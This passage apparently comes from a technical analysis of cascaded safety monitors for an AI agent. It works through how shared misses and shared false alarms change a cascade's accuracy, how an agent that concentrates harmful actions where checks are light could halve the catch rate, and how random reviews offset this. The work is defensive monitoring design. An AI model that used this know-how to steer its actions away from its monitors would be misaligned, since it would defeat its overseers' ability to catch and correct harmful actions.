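Shared misses affect a cascade differently from shared false alarms. A miss at either stage lets a harmful case through. Suppose the filter catches 93.4% of harmful cases and the second stage, tested on its own, catches 90%. The cascade catches 90% if the second stage misses every case the filter misses, but only 83.4% if their misses never overlap.

Shared false alarms, by contrast, make the cascade less accurate. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless cases and the second stage, on its own, wrongly flags 4.7%. If these errors are independent, the cascade's false-alarm rate is 0.4%. If the filter also flags every harmless case that the second stage wrongly flags, the rate is 4.7%, almost 12 times as high. An ideal pair of monitors would therefore catch the same harmful cases but wrongly flag different harmless ones.

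An operator therefore can't predict a cascade's performance from separate tests of its stages. Auto mode's figures avoid this problem because Anthropic measured the whole pipeline. An operator who replaces one stage has to measure the whole pipeline again.

### When the monitored model adapts

The budget assumes that harmful actions are spread across cases as they were in the test. But an agent might behave worse where it has learned that checks are light. If half of the harmful actions moved to cases that the filter always passes, auto mode's catch rate would fall from 83% to about 42%, and a better second stage couldn't recover any of the loss.

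Random checks are more useful in this situation. If the reasoning stage reviews 2% of unflagged actions and detects 89% of the harmful ones it reviews, each harmful action that passes the filter has a 1.8% chance of being caught. But an agent that takes 25 such actions has a 36% chance of being caught at least once, and one that takes 100 has an 83% chance. Reviewing 10% of unflagged actions would use about 0.46 units per action and raise the chance after 25 such actions to 90%. These estimates assume that the agent can't tell which actions the operator will check, and that the reasoning stage's errors are independent across actions. For a single irreversible action, such as deleting a production database, a larger filter or narrower permissions would give more protection than random checks.
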